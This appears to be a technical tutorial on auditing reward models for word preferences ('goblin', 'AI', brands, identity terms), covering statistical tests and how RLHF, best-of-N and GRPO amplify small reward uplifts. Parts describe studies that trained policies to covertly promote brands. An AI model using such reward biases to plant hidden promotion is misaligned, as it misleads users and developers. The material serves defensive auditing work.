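An auditor can narrow down the cause by comparing checkpoints from immediately before and after reinforcement learning, so that fine-tuning examples can't explain the change. Even then, a word may have become more likely because it appeared in better answers, as "AI" did in the keyword experiment. The auditor still has to score edited pairs to find out whether the reward model favours the word itself.

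The choice of text also matters. One of the 52 claims was that reward models prefer Spanish responses that mention a colour. Colour words appeared on the list only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. A search for the goblin habit might likewise have needed text that began with the Nerdy system prompt. The tokenizer may also split "goblin" into pieces, and someone would then have to recognize the word from a fragment on the list.

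## Measuring uplift across datasets and reward models

A candidate word may raise the reward only on some kinds of prompt or only with some reward models. An auditor therefore has to combine many paired comparisons without obscuring those differences. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed a test for the related question of whether superficial changes to a text make a reward model less sure which of two responses is better. They applied it to 26 reward models on five subsets of RM-Bench, a benchmark that gives a preferred and a rejected response for each prompt. The subsets cover chat, mathematics, code and two kinds of safety request.

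### The test

For each example, the researchers first calculate the reward model's confidence in the preferred response, $M_i$, which is the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing it over the rejected one. They then alter the text, calculate the new confidence $M'_i$ and take the drop, $\Delta_i = M_i - M'_i$. With $\bar\Delta$ as the average drop over $N$ examples and $s_\Delta$ as the standard deviation of the drops, the test statistic and the effect size are

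$$t = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s_\Delta/\sqrt{N}}, \qquad d = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s_\Delta}.$$

The effect size is a paired version of Cohen's $d$. Since $t = d\sqrt{N}$, a tiny effect can produce a large $t$ if there are enough examples, so an audit should report both $d$ and $t$.

A textbook t-test assumes that the drops follow a normal distribution, at least in small samples. Zang and colleagues checked this and found frequent, clear violations. They use a permutation test instead. If an alteration has no effect, each drop is as likely to be positive as negative, so a program can flip the signs at random and recalculate $t$. It repeats this $B$ times and counts the number of times, $c$, that the result is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

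$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

Adding 1 to both numbers prevents a p-value of zero, which a finite number of random flips could never justify.

The same test works for uplift. The nine invented pairs from the first section had an average uplift of +0.17. If each pair came from a different prompt, the nine differences have only 512 possible combinations of signs, so an auditor can try them all. The average is at least +0.17 in 188 of those combinations, which gives a p-value of 0.37, so the nine pairs are no evidence of a preference.

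With ten alterations per model, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.005 for each significant result. Zang and colleagues adapt the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The standard procedure sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, and so on up to 0.050. The last p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, as do all those before it. The adapted version relaxes the thresholds for a group of alterations in which real effects appear to be common.

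### One reward model under ten alterations

The table shows the chat results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. A positive effect size means that the alteration lowered the model's confidence in the preferred response.

| Alteration | What it changes | Effect size | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis formats | Prompt: adds quotation marks or similar | 0.067 | None |
| Punctuation habits | Prompt: adds spaces around punctuation | 0.143 | None |
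| Irrelevant username | Prompt: adds a random Twitter name | 0.188 | p < 0.05 |
| Irrelevant web link | Prompt: adds a random link | 0.255 | p < 0.01 |
| Character noise | Prompt: adds typing errors | 0.271 | p < 0.001 |
| Length extension | Response: makes it longer and more detailed | −0.382 | None |
| Structured presentation | Response: adds Markdown structure | −0.489 | None |
| Synonym transformation | Response: replaces key words | 0.449 | p < 0.001 |
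| Language conversion | Response: translates it | 0.549 | p < 0.001 |
| Structured language conversion | Response: translates, lengthens and structures it | 0.171 | p < 0.05 |

Synonyms lowered this model's confidence by an average of 0.449 standard deviations of the drops. A random link after the user's question also lowered it, by 0.255. Longer and more structured responses made the model more confident. The large negative numbers are not marked as significant because the test detects only losses of confidence. An audit of a word should test for effects in both directions, since a reward model may penalize the word.

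Across all 26 models, changes to responses did more harm than changes to prompts. On the chat subset, they caused a significant loss of confidence in 66 of 130 combinations of model and alteration, compared with 41 of 130 for changes to prompts. Most of the difference comes from translation, which caused a significant loss in 22 models, and synonyms, which did so in 20. The other three changes to responses caused one in 24 of 78 combinations, or 31 percent, about the same rate as changes to prompts. Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the models failed on both kinds of change, but their table of chat results shows significant losses on both for only 15.

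To test whether these weaknesses matter in training, the researchers chose five reward models with low effect sizes and five with high ones. They used each to train one policy on clean data and another on altered prompts and responses, and GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers. The higher a reward model's effect size, the worse the policy trained on altered data did relative to the one trained on clean data (rank correlation −0.881). The change in the reward model's accuracy predicted the outcome much less well (−0.261). Choosing models from the two extremes probably strengthened the first correlation, and ten models is a small sample.

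### What the results imply about words

Synonym transformation comes closest to a word audit. Many reward models lost confidence when the wording changed, so Zang and colleagues suggest that reward models may depend more on surface wording than on meaning. The result suggests that word choice affects rewards, but it doesn't identify any word that reward models favour.

The alteration also changes much more than one word. In the researchers' example, it rewrites most of a sentence about flæskesteg, a Danish pork roast. The original wrongly calls it a "roast beef dish", and the new version no longer mentions beef. If that was the rejected response, the rewrite removed a reason for rejecting it, and a good reward model should have become less confident. In the length-extension example, the original correctly works out that the 23rd of a month starting on a Monday is a Tuesday, but the longer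 version wrongly gives Wednesday. Two examples are too few to establish how common such errors were, but some of the measured losses may be correct responses to changes in content.

A second limitation would remain even with perfect edits. Zang and colleagues' test allows both responses in an example to change. If a reward model gives a fixed bonus to any response with "goblin", and the alteration adds the word to both responses, the bonus cancels just as a prompt's constant $c(x)$ does, so the test can't detect it, however large it is.

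*DynaCF* (2026), which aims to make reward models rely less on superficial cues, avoids this cancellation by altering only the preferred response. Subtracting the new gap from the old one then removes the rejected response from the calculation:

$$\big[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big] - \big[r(x,y_w^{\text{edited}}) - r(x,y_l)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_w^{\text{edited}}).$$

This leaves the reward difference between the two outputs in an ordinary edited pair. *DynaCF* uses the absolute value of that difference, so an auditor would have to keep the sign to learn whether the word raises or lowers the reward.

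Measuring an effect by the change in confidence also distorts its size. If an edit reduces the reward gap from 5 points to 4, confidence falls by only 0.011. If it reduces the gap from 0.5 to −0.5, confidence falls by 0.245, about 22 times as much for the same one-point change. This difference is useful for judging whether the reward model will pick the wrong response, but an auditor measuring a word's uplift should use the rewards themselves.

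### A common scale for uplift

Rewards have to be put on a common scale before an auditor can compare uplift across reward models, because, as Christian and colleagues found, the models' scores differ greatly in range. A suitable unit is the typical spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt. To calculate it, the auditor samples several responses to each of $J$ prompts, finds the variance $s_j^2$ of the rewards for each prompt $j$, and takes the square root of the average:

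$$s_W = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} s_j^2}, \qquad \text{standardised uplift} = \frac{\text{uplift}}{s_W}.$$

Uplift should be measured against the spread of scores within each prompt, because training compares a response with other responses to the same prompt. The spread of all the scores together also includes differences between prompts. Suppose that responses to a story prompt score around 6, responses to a database prompt score around −2, and the standard deviation within each prompt is 0.5. The standard deviation across both prompts is then about 4, so an uplift of 0.25 is half of the spread within a prompt but only 6 percent of the overall spread.

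An auditor should divide uplift by the spread of rewards among the policy's unedited responses, calculated separately for each reward model and dataset. On some datasets, nearly all responses to a prompt may earn the same reward, and dividing by a spread close to zero makes a trivial uplift look very large. Reporting the raw uplift and the spread alongside the ratio guards against this.

Standardised uplift divides the average uplift by the standard deviation of rewards within a prompt, while the effect size $d$ divides it by the standard deviation of the paired differences. Suppose a word adds 0.2 points on average, rewards within a prompt have a standard deviation of 2.0, and the differences between edited pairs have a standard deviation of 0.4. The standardised uplift is 0.1 and $d$ is 0.5. The word raises the reward fairly consistently, but its effect is small compared with how much rewards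 vary between responses to the same prompt.

### Prompts as the independent units

If a policy writes 16 responses to a prompt and four of them mention goblins, the responses form 4 × 12 = 48 natural pairs. These pairs provide far fewer than 48 independent pieces of evidence, because they reuse the same 16 responses and all reflect how well goblins suit that prompt.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the standard remedy for language model tests with related questions, which is to calculate a clustered standard error. With $d_{ic}$ as the reward difference of pair $i$ from prompt $c$, and $\bar d$ as the average over all $n$ pairs, it is

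$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}\big(d_{ic} - \bar d\,\big)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds up the deviations within a prompt before squaring the total. The standard error therefore grows if the deviations tend to have the same sign, but stays close to the ordinary standard error if they are unrelated, because they mostly cancel. A simpler method is to average the differences within each prompt and treat each average as one observation. This gives the same answer, apart from a negligible correction, when every prompt has the same number of pairs.

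The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small, which would make the true values about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

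For the same reason, an auditor with a fixed budget should spend it on more prompts. Suppose that the differences have a variance of 1, of which 0.3 comes from differences between prompts and 0.7 from differences among pairs for the same prompt. One pair from each of 1,000 prompts gives the average uplift a variance of 1/1,000, or 0.001. Ten pairs from each of 100 prompts give

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.7/10}{100} = 0.0037.$$

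Both designs use 1,000 pairs, but the second is only as informative as 270 independent pairs. Adding more pairs per prompt could never reduce its variance below 0.003.

In a word audit, ten differently worded requests for debugging help should also count as one cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides paired and clustered comparisons for language model evaluations, so auditors don't have to program these calculations themselves.

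### Averages that hide a strong preference

Opposite effects can cancel out when an auditor pools datasets, as the uplift of triple spaces nearly did across topics. When Zang and colleagues put quotation marks around the prompt, the effect sizes for internlm2-1_8b-reward on the five subsets averaged about −0.01. But the effect size was −0.595 on safety requests that a model should accept and +0.543 on those it should refuse. The quotation marks made the reward model more confident in the right response to the first kind of request and less confident in the right response to the second. They may have made it favour answering over refusing. Two larger models in the same series showed the same reversal.

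The invented results below show how this could happen with "goblin". Each dataset has one edited pair for each of 400 prompts, and each standardised uplift has a standard error of 0.05.

| Dataset | Standardised uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Playful explanations | +0.40 | +0.30 to +0.50 |
| News summaries | −0.05 | −0.15 to +0.05 |
| Code repair | −0.08 | −0.18 to +0.02 |
| Medical advice | −0.12 | −0.22 to −0.02 |
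| Business emails | −0.15 | −0.25 to −0.05 |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.04 to +0.04 |

An equivalence test treats an effect as negligible if its interval lies within limits chosen in advance, here ±0.05. The average in the last row would pass this test. The positive-uplift share is 20 percent, which suggests that the reward model tends to penalize the word. But in playful explanations the uplift is 0.40, and its interval is far from zero.

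To measure the variation between datasets, let $u_k$ be the uplift in dataset $k$, $\text{SE}_k$ its standard error and $\bar u$ the average weighted by precision, which equals the plain average here. Cochran's $Q$ compares the observed variation with what sampling error would produce:

$$Q = \sum_k \frac{(u_k - \bar u)^2}{\text{SE}_k^2} = \frac{0.2058}{0.0025} \approx 82.$$

If all five datasets had the same true uplift, $Q$ would average 4, so a value of 82 can't be due to chance. The variance of the five uplifts is 0.2058/4 = 0.0515. Subtracting the 0.0025 due to sampling error and taking the square root gives an estimated standard deviation between datasets of 0.22. An auditor should report this figure next to the average, because it shows that the average describes none of the datasets well.

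The interval for the average is ±0.04 if the claim covers only these five datasets. If the datasets are meant to represent prompts in general, each one counts as a single independent observation, and with only five the interval widens to about ±0.28.

Weighting the datasets by their share of real use may hide the preference further. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses. If playful explanations made up the same share of the prompts and the other four datasets split the rest equally, the average uplift would be about −0.09. The reward model would appear to penalize goblins, even though it strongly encouraged them where the policy was most likely to write them. An auditor should therefore choose the groups of prompts before looking at the scores and publish the result for each group. If the auditor notices a pattern only afterwards, they should confirm it on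 new prompts.

Pooling results over reward models can also be misleading because the models may not be independent. Half of the 26 models that Zang and colleagues tested have Llama 3 or 3.1 in their names. Reward models can inherit word preferences from their base models, so if all 13 favoured a word, that might reflect one inherited preference. Reporting results separately for each reward model, grouped by base model, would make this visible.

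### How many pairs an audit needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two language models. It also works for responses with and without a word:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\big)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent prompts and $\delta$ is the smallest uplift the auditor wants to detect. The true uplift varies between prompts with variance $\omega^2$. Each prompt has $K_A$ responses with the word and $K_B$ without it. Within a prompt, the rewards of these two groups have variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$. For a test at the 5 percent level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an uplift of size $\delta$, $z_\beta$ is 0.84.

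With one pair per prompt, the large bracket is simply the variance of the paired differences. To detect an uplift of 0.1 standard deviations of those differences, an auditor needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.1^2} = 784 \text{ pairs}.$$

Halving the uplift quadruples the number, to 3,136. An uplift of 0.5 standard deviations needs only 32 pairs.

A preference present in every dataset may not show up in the small ones. If the true uplift were 0.1 standard deviations in every dataset and each had 51 pairs, about 76 percent of the datasets would show a positive average. OpenAI's figure of 76.2 percent is therefore compatible with a reward that favoured goblins in all of them.

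Edited pairs need far smaller samples than natural pairs because the two responses are nearly identical, so their rewards are highly correlated. In the earlier example, the word adds 0.2 points and rewards within a prompt have a standard deviation of 2.0. The reward differences within edited pairs had a standard deviation of 0.4, so 32 pairs are enough to detect the uplift. Two separately sampled responses differ in many other ways, and their reward difference has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so detecting the same uplift takes 1,568 natural pairs. Comparing each response that has the word with the average of 15 that lack it reduces the number of prompts to about 836, provided the true uplift doesn't vary between prompts.

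A rare word seldom appears in the responses to as many as 784 prompts. Suppose one response in 1,000 mentions goblins and the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. If the mentions are spread randomly, only 1.6 percent of prompts will have a response with the word, so finding 784 of them would take about 49,000 prompts and 790,000 responses. Real mentions probably cluster in the responses to certain prompts, which would raise the number of prompts needed. The records of a large training run might contain enough, but an auditor who wants a separate estimate for each of 21 datasets would need about 16.6 million responses.

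More edited pairs can't make up for a shortage of natural pairs, because they don't measure what else tends to accompany the word in the policy's own responses. An auditor with only 60 natural pairs, each from a different prompt, can still report their average difference with an interval. But a sample of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an uplift only if the uplift is at least 0.36 standard deviations of the paired differences, so a result near zero wouldn't rule out a sizeable preference.

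## When a word preference changes the trained model

A policy trained with a small reward uplift for "goblin" may mention goblins constantly or no more than before. The outcome depends on how strongly the training method responds to differences in reward and how often the policy used the word before training.

### The odds formula

For training with a KL penalty, the effect has an exact formula. It follows from the optimal policy introduced with the log-ratio score, which multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

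$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see why this policy is optimal, solve for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective $J$. For a single prompt, this gives

$$J = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this result.

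Now suppose that the reward is $r_0(x,y)$ for a response without the word and $r_0(x,y) + \Delta$ for a response with it. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting policy uses the word, and $p'$ the probability under $\pi^*$. Adding up $\pi^*$ over the responses with the word and dividing by the sum over the others removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{\Delta/\beta}\;\frac{\sum_{\text{with}}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_0/\beta}}{\sum_{\text{without}}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_0/\beta}}.$$

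If the rest of the reward has nothing to do with the word, the average of $e^{r_0/\beta}$ is the same in both groups, and the fraction reduces to the starting odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{\Delta/\beta}\;\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A constant uplift $\Delta$ therefore multiplies the odds of the word by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The table shows the effect of the keyword experiment's uplift of 0.61 at two starting rates, that experiment's 19.4 percent and one response in 10,000.

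| β | Odds multiplied by | Starting at 19.4% | Starting at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (illustrative) | 1.4 | 25% | 0.014% |
| 0.5 (illustrative) | 3.4 | 45% | 0.034% |
| 0.1 (illustrative) | 446 | 99% | 4.3% |
| 0.001 (used for PPO) | about $10^{265}$ | 100% | 100% |

At the β that Hahm and colleagues used for PPO, the optimal policy would use "AI" in every response, however rare the word was at the start. Some developers drop the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that it is unnecessary when a fixed rule checks the answers in place of a reward model. If a run without the penalty also includes a reward model for style, nothing in the objective limits how common a favoured word becomes.

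### Why real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the end point of training, which real runs seldom reach. When Hahm and colleagues trained two ordinary models on the biased reward, "AI" became only modestly more common. If those reward models also had an uplift of 0.61, the increases match the optima for β values of about 0.7 and 1.7, hundreds of times the nominal 0.001. The checkpoints with the best answers came long before the optimum, so the length of training limited the increase in "AI" far more than the penalty did.

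The assumption that the rest of the reward is unrelated to the word failed badly for the policy that Hahm and colleagues had trained to put "AI" in its good answers. Its responses with "AI" scored 8.48 points higher than its other responses. If that gap held within each prompt, even a β of 2 would raise the share of responses with "AI" from 19.4 to 94 percent, whereas the uplift of 0.61 alone would raise it to 25 percent. The formula therefore predicts how much of the increase the word's own reward would cause if it uses the uplift from edited pairs, and gives a rough prediction of the total increase if it uses the gap from natural pairs.

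The formula is also inaccurate when the uplift varies between prompts. In the invented example from the section on edited pairs, "goblin" added 0.35 points to a playful response and subtracted 0.25 from a plain one, an average of +0.05. Suppose half of the prompts call for each style, the word starts at 0.1 percent in both, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy then uses the word in 3.2 percent of playful responses and 0.008 percent of plain ones, or 1.6 percent overall. With the average uplift, the formula predicts 0.16 percent, a tenth of the correct rate.

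Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change on prompts where the reward doesn't apply. But OpenAI found that mentions of goblins also increased without the Nerdy prompt. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an auditor can't use the formula to rule out transfer between prompts.

### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, a word can win only if at least one of the $N$ responses contains it. If each response has the word with probability $p$ and a response with the word always scores highest, the share of selected responses with the word is

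$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

For a rate of 20 percent and $N = 16$, this gives $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or 97 percent. Hahm and colleagues observed 60 percent.

Part of the gap comes from the trigger phrase. The policy used "AI" in 42.4 percent of responses to prompts with "can you" and 11.8 percent of responses to other prompts. About 20 percent of the prompts in HH-RLHF contain the phrase. If the reward model always scored responses containing "AI" highest, best-of-16 would select one for practically all prompts with the trigger and 87 percent of the others, or 89 percent overall. The trigger therefore accounts for only about 8 of the 37 missing percentage points.

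The rest of the gap could mean that responses with "AI" sometimes lost to responses without it, or that the word's rate varied further among prompts. Uneven rates alone can produce a gap of this size. In a hypothetical case where the policy used "AI" in a third of its responses to 60 percent of prompts and never on the others, its average rate would be 20 percent, and best-of-16 would select "AI" for 60 percent of prompts. Uneven rates are the likelier explanation because selection favoured "AI" almost as strongly as it could for the policy trained without a trigger, which means the word rarely lost there.

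The formula also implies that best-of-N can multiply a word's rate by at most $N$, so with $N = 16$, a word found in one response per 10,000 can't exceed 0.16 percent of responses. A slight preference has a much smaller effect. If rewards for the same prompt follow a normal distribution and a rare word adds a tenth of their standard deviation, best-of-16 makes the word only about 19 percent more frequent. If the word adds half a standard deviation, it becomes about 2.2 times as frequent.

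### Group-normalised training

Reinforcement learning can respond much more strongly to a slight preference. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, samples a group of $K$ responses to each prompt and scores them. It then gives each response an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative one less likely.

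Suppose 16 responses earn the same reward, except that one contains "goblin" and earns $\Delta$ more. The average rises by $\Delta/16$, so that response is $15\Delta/16$ above it. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{15}\,\Delta/16$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$A = \frac{15\Delta/16}{\sqrt{15}\,\Delta/16} = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.9.$$

The uplift cancels out, so an uplift of 0.01 has the same effect as an uplift of 10. This advantage is also the largest that any response in a group of 16 can have. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by 15 instead of 16 and lowers the maximum to 3.75. The maximum is higher in larger groups. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question, so a single response with the word could have an advantage of 7.9.

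Implementations add a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes, but the constant protects only against very small differences. With a constant of 0.0001, an uplift of 0.001 would still produce an advantage of 2.7.

Exact ties are unlikely when a reward model gives every response a slightly different score, but they are common when a program marks answers right or wrong. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of responses with zero advantage because every answer in their group was right or every answer was wrong rose from about 40 to 69 percent during the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. Normally such a group has no effect on training, but if the developer adds a small style bonus, that bonus alone determines the group's advantages. A bonus that reacted only to "goblin" would then give the one response containing the word the maximum advantage. If the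 bonus also varied among the other 15 responses, that advantage would be smaller, because the bonus's spread across the whole group would set the scale of the advantages.

### When quality outweighs the word

Large differences in quality have the opposite effect. In the table, "goblin" adds 0.2 points to one response in each group of 16. The last column gives the advantage without dividing by $\sigma$.

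| Rewards of the other 15 responses | Reward with "goblin" | GRPO advantage | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5.0 | 5.2 | +3.87 | +0.19 |
| Eight at 6.0, seven at 2.0 | 2.2 (a poor answer) | −0.91 | −1.81 |
| Seven at 6.0, eight at 2.0 | 6.2 (a good answer) | +1.09 | +2.19 |

In the second group, training makes the response with "goblin" less likely even though the word raised its reward. The other poor answers have an advantage of −1.01, so the word raised this response's advantage by only about 0.10. In groups like these, whether training encourages the word depends on the quality of the answer.

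If "goblin" is equally likely to appear in good and poor answers, its advantage averages about +0.09 per mention, with random variation of about 1 either way. After $M$ mentions, the systematic part adds up to $0.09M$ and the random part to about $\sqrt{M}$. These are equal after roughly 130 mentions. Before that, chance could easily make the word rarer, but after several thousand mentions the preference will almost certainly make it more common. If the word appears more often in good answers, as "AI" did, differences in quality add to the preference's effect instead of obscuring it.

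### Variants without the division

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division and uses $A_i = r_i - \bar r$. They objected that GRPO gives extra weight to questions with little variation in reward, such as those the policy almost always gets right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a group of eight responses split 7 to 1, in which the odd response out has an advantage 2.65 times as large as it would in an even split. Without the division, the advantage from a word preference is proportional to the uplift. In the tied group, an uplift of 0.01 produces an advantage of 0.009 instead of 3.87.

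Another method, RLOO, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that RLOO's advantages equal those of Dr. GRPO multiplied by $K/(K-1)$, so the advantage in the tied group is exactly $\Delta$.

Experiments suggest that dividing by the standard deviation of the scores for a prompt's responses can hurt results when those scores come from a reward model. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compared three training methods with and without this division, using a Bradley-Terry style reward. Leaving it out improved 14 of 15 results. For plain GRPO, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat responses, rose from 48.7 to 52.6 percent. The proposed explanation is that the division magnifies noise when the responses to a prompt have nearly equal scores. Leaving it out made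 little difference for right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation, where magnified differences led models to exploit flaws in the reward.

A word preference should be a worse problem than noise, because noise averages out over many groups while a preference keeps the same sign. But these experiments did not track individual words. The division may also matter less elsewhere. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) reports almost the same results on a set of opinion questions with and without the division. The same paper notes that in a group of two, normalisation preserves only the sign of the reward difference. The size of the uplift then has no effect, and the average push on a word depends only on its win rate.

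### Base rates

Reinforcement learning can't reward a word that the policy never produces. Liu and colleagues make this point about mathematics, where a model that never samples a correct solution has nothing to learn from. If a word appears in one response per 10,000, the share of groups of 16 that contain it is

$$1 - 0.9999^{16} \approx 0.16\%.$$

About one group in 625 contains the word, and the others provide no information about it. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained on 16 prompts per step, with 16 responses each, for 40 steps. Such a word would appear about once in those 10,240 responses. Rarity offers less protection in a larger run. Shao and colleagues had around 144,000 questions, and one pass through them with 64 responses each would include about 920 mentions.

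A simple model shows how much the starting rate matters. Suppose a single number, the log-odds of the word, controls how often the policy uses it, and training uses advantages without the division. Each step then changes that number by $\eta\,\Delta\,p(1-p)$ on average, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a rare word, this means that $p$ grows by $\eta\,\Delta\,p^2$ per step, so the number of steps $t$ until the word is common is about

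$$t \approx \frac{1}{\eta\,\Delta\,p_0},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting rate. A word that starts at 1 percent takes a hundredth of the time of one that starts at 0.01 percent. Making the word ten times as common shortens the time as much as making the uplift ten times as large.

A system prompt can raise the starting rate enough for the word preference to change the trained model. If a playful prompt makes the policy use "goblin" in one response per 100, then 15 percent of groups contain the word instead of 0.16 percent. In ChatGPT, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as others, though that ratio comes from models that had already been through the training. Earlier fine-tuning on text containing the word also raises the starting rate, and rewards for related words can too. If training favours "gremlin" and playful metaphors in general, the policy may start using "goblin"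 without ever having been rewarded for it.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards gives rare words a further advantage once they appear. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that, for large groups and right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO weights an improvement at success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If the word is the only thing that affects the reward, $p$ is the share of outputs that contain it, so the weight is 2 at 50 percent and about 10 at 1 percent.

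### A decision procedure

An auditor who has found a word preference can use these results to decide whether to act on it.

1. Calculate the uplift from edited pairs and from natural pairs, and divide both by the spread of rewards within a prompt. Call the result $d$, and use the value from natural pairs for the forecast in step 4.
2. Count the word in the policy's rollouts, separately for each system prompt used in training.
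3. Find out how many rollouts the reward will score and what weight it has in the total reward. Reduce $d$ accordingly if other rewards are added to it. Multiplying the number of rollouts by the word's rate gives the expected number of mentions, $M$.
4. Calculate $d\sqrt{M}$, which compares the systematic push on the word with the random one. Below about 1, luck matters more than the preference. Above about 3, expect the word's frequency to change. In runs that divide by the group's spread, also check how often groups are tied apart from this reward, because $d$ understates the push in those groups.
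5. Check whether anyone will reuse the outputs as training data.
6. Imagine the word at ten times its present rate in every kind of conversation, or missing from all of them, and ask who would be harmed.

The last step determines how much evidence the auditor should require. A harmless word is worth acting on only if its frequency is likely to change noticeably or the outputs will be reused. If the word is harmful, a well-established uplift is enough reason to act, even when the forecast is uncertain.

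A word preference that affects only a small share of training can still have wider effects, since the goblin habit also appeared outside the Nerdy personality. Reusing outputs as fine-tuning examples can start the feedback loop that OpenAI described, but reusing them as preference data can have the opposite effect if the word is already very common. Hahm and colleagues repeatedly added responses from their best policy to the preference data and trained again from the original model. By the fifth round, both responses contained "AI" in 64.5 percent of pairs, up from 3.1 percent in the first. Such pairs give no evidence for or against the word, and its use grew more slowly, but the quality of the responses also improved more slowly.

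### A tic, a brand and an identity term

The figures below are invented.

| | "Goblin" | A shoe brand | A term for gay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised uplift $d$ | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Rate in the scored rollouts | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Rollouts scored | 200,000 (playful prompt) | 50,000 (shopping advice) | 200,000 (general requests) |
| Mentions $M$ | 2,000 | 10,000 | 400 |
| $d\sqrt{M}$ | +4.5 | +5.0 | −1.0 |
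| Harm if it spreads | Irritation | Distorted advice | Avoidance of legitimate subjects |

"Goblin" will probably become more common under the playful prompt, but the harm is slight. If no one reuses the outputs, the developer could reasonably leave the reward unchanged and track how often the word appears. If the outputs will become fine-tuning data, it is better to act before adding them.

The brand has half the uplift of "goblin" but deserves a faster response. At an illustrative β of 0.1, an uplift of 0.03 points would raise the share of answers naming the brand from 20 to 25 percent. No single user would notice, yet the change could be worth a great deal to the company. Preference labels offer little protection against this. Hahm and colleagues trained policies to promote Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike in their good answers and had GPT-4.1 rank the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness.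 The promoted brand appeared only in the chosen response in 37 to 39 percent of pairs and only in the rejected one in at most 0.16 percent. Best-of-N sampling then made all three brands more common. Before acting, the auditor should swap the brand for its rivals in otherwise identical answers and check whether the product is better for the user who asked.

The forecast for the identity term is inconclusive because the systematic and random pushes are about equal. The auditor should still act, because some reward models gave very low scores to words for groups of people, which makes a real penalty plausible. Counting words is a poor way to detect the effects of such a penalty, and hardly anyone will notice if a term falls from 0.2 percent of responses to 0.05 percent.

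The penalty for mentioning gay people affects training only on prompts where the mention is optional, such as a request for a short story about a couple or a list of groups that a health campaign should reach. If one response out of 16 mentions gay people and the rewards are otherwise tied, GRPO gives that response an advantage of −3.9. When a user asks about the history of gay marriage, every response will mention gay people, so the penalty applies to all of them equally and cancels, just as a constant for the prompt does. An audit limited to questions about gay people would therefore find the penalty in edited pairs but miss the prompts where it changes the policy.

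### Whether to ignore small tics

Developers have good reason to ignore most small tics. A search over a whole vocabulary will find far more preferences than anyone can investigate, and many concern words that the policy almost never produces. OpenAI wrote that one goblin in an answer "could be harmless, even charming". Corrections also have drawbacks. Two of the reward-model designs that slowed the spread of the word "AI" also produced smaller gains in quality, and a developer who penalises every playful word may end up with a dull model.

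How common a tic is now is a poor guide to how common it will become. OpenAI's first count of goblins did not look alarming, but by the time the researchers found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. An uplift that looks negligible in an audit can also produce the maximum advantage in a group whose rewards are otherwise tied. An odd word may also be a symptom of a wider fault in the reward. OpenAI valued its investigation partly because it showed how rewards can shape behaviour in unexpected ways, and it gained new tools for auditing its models.

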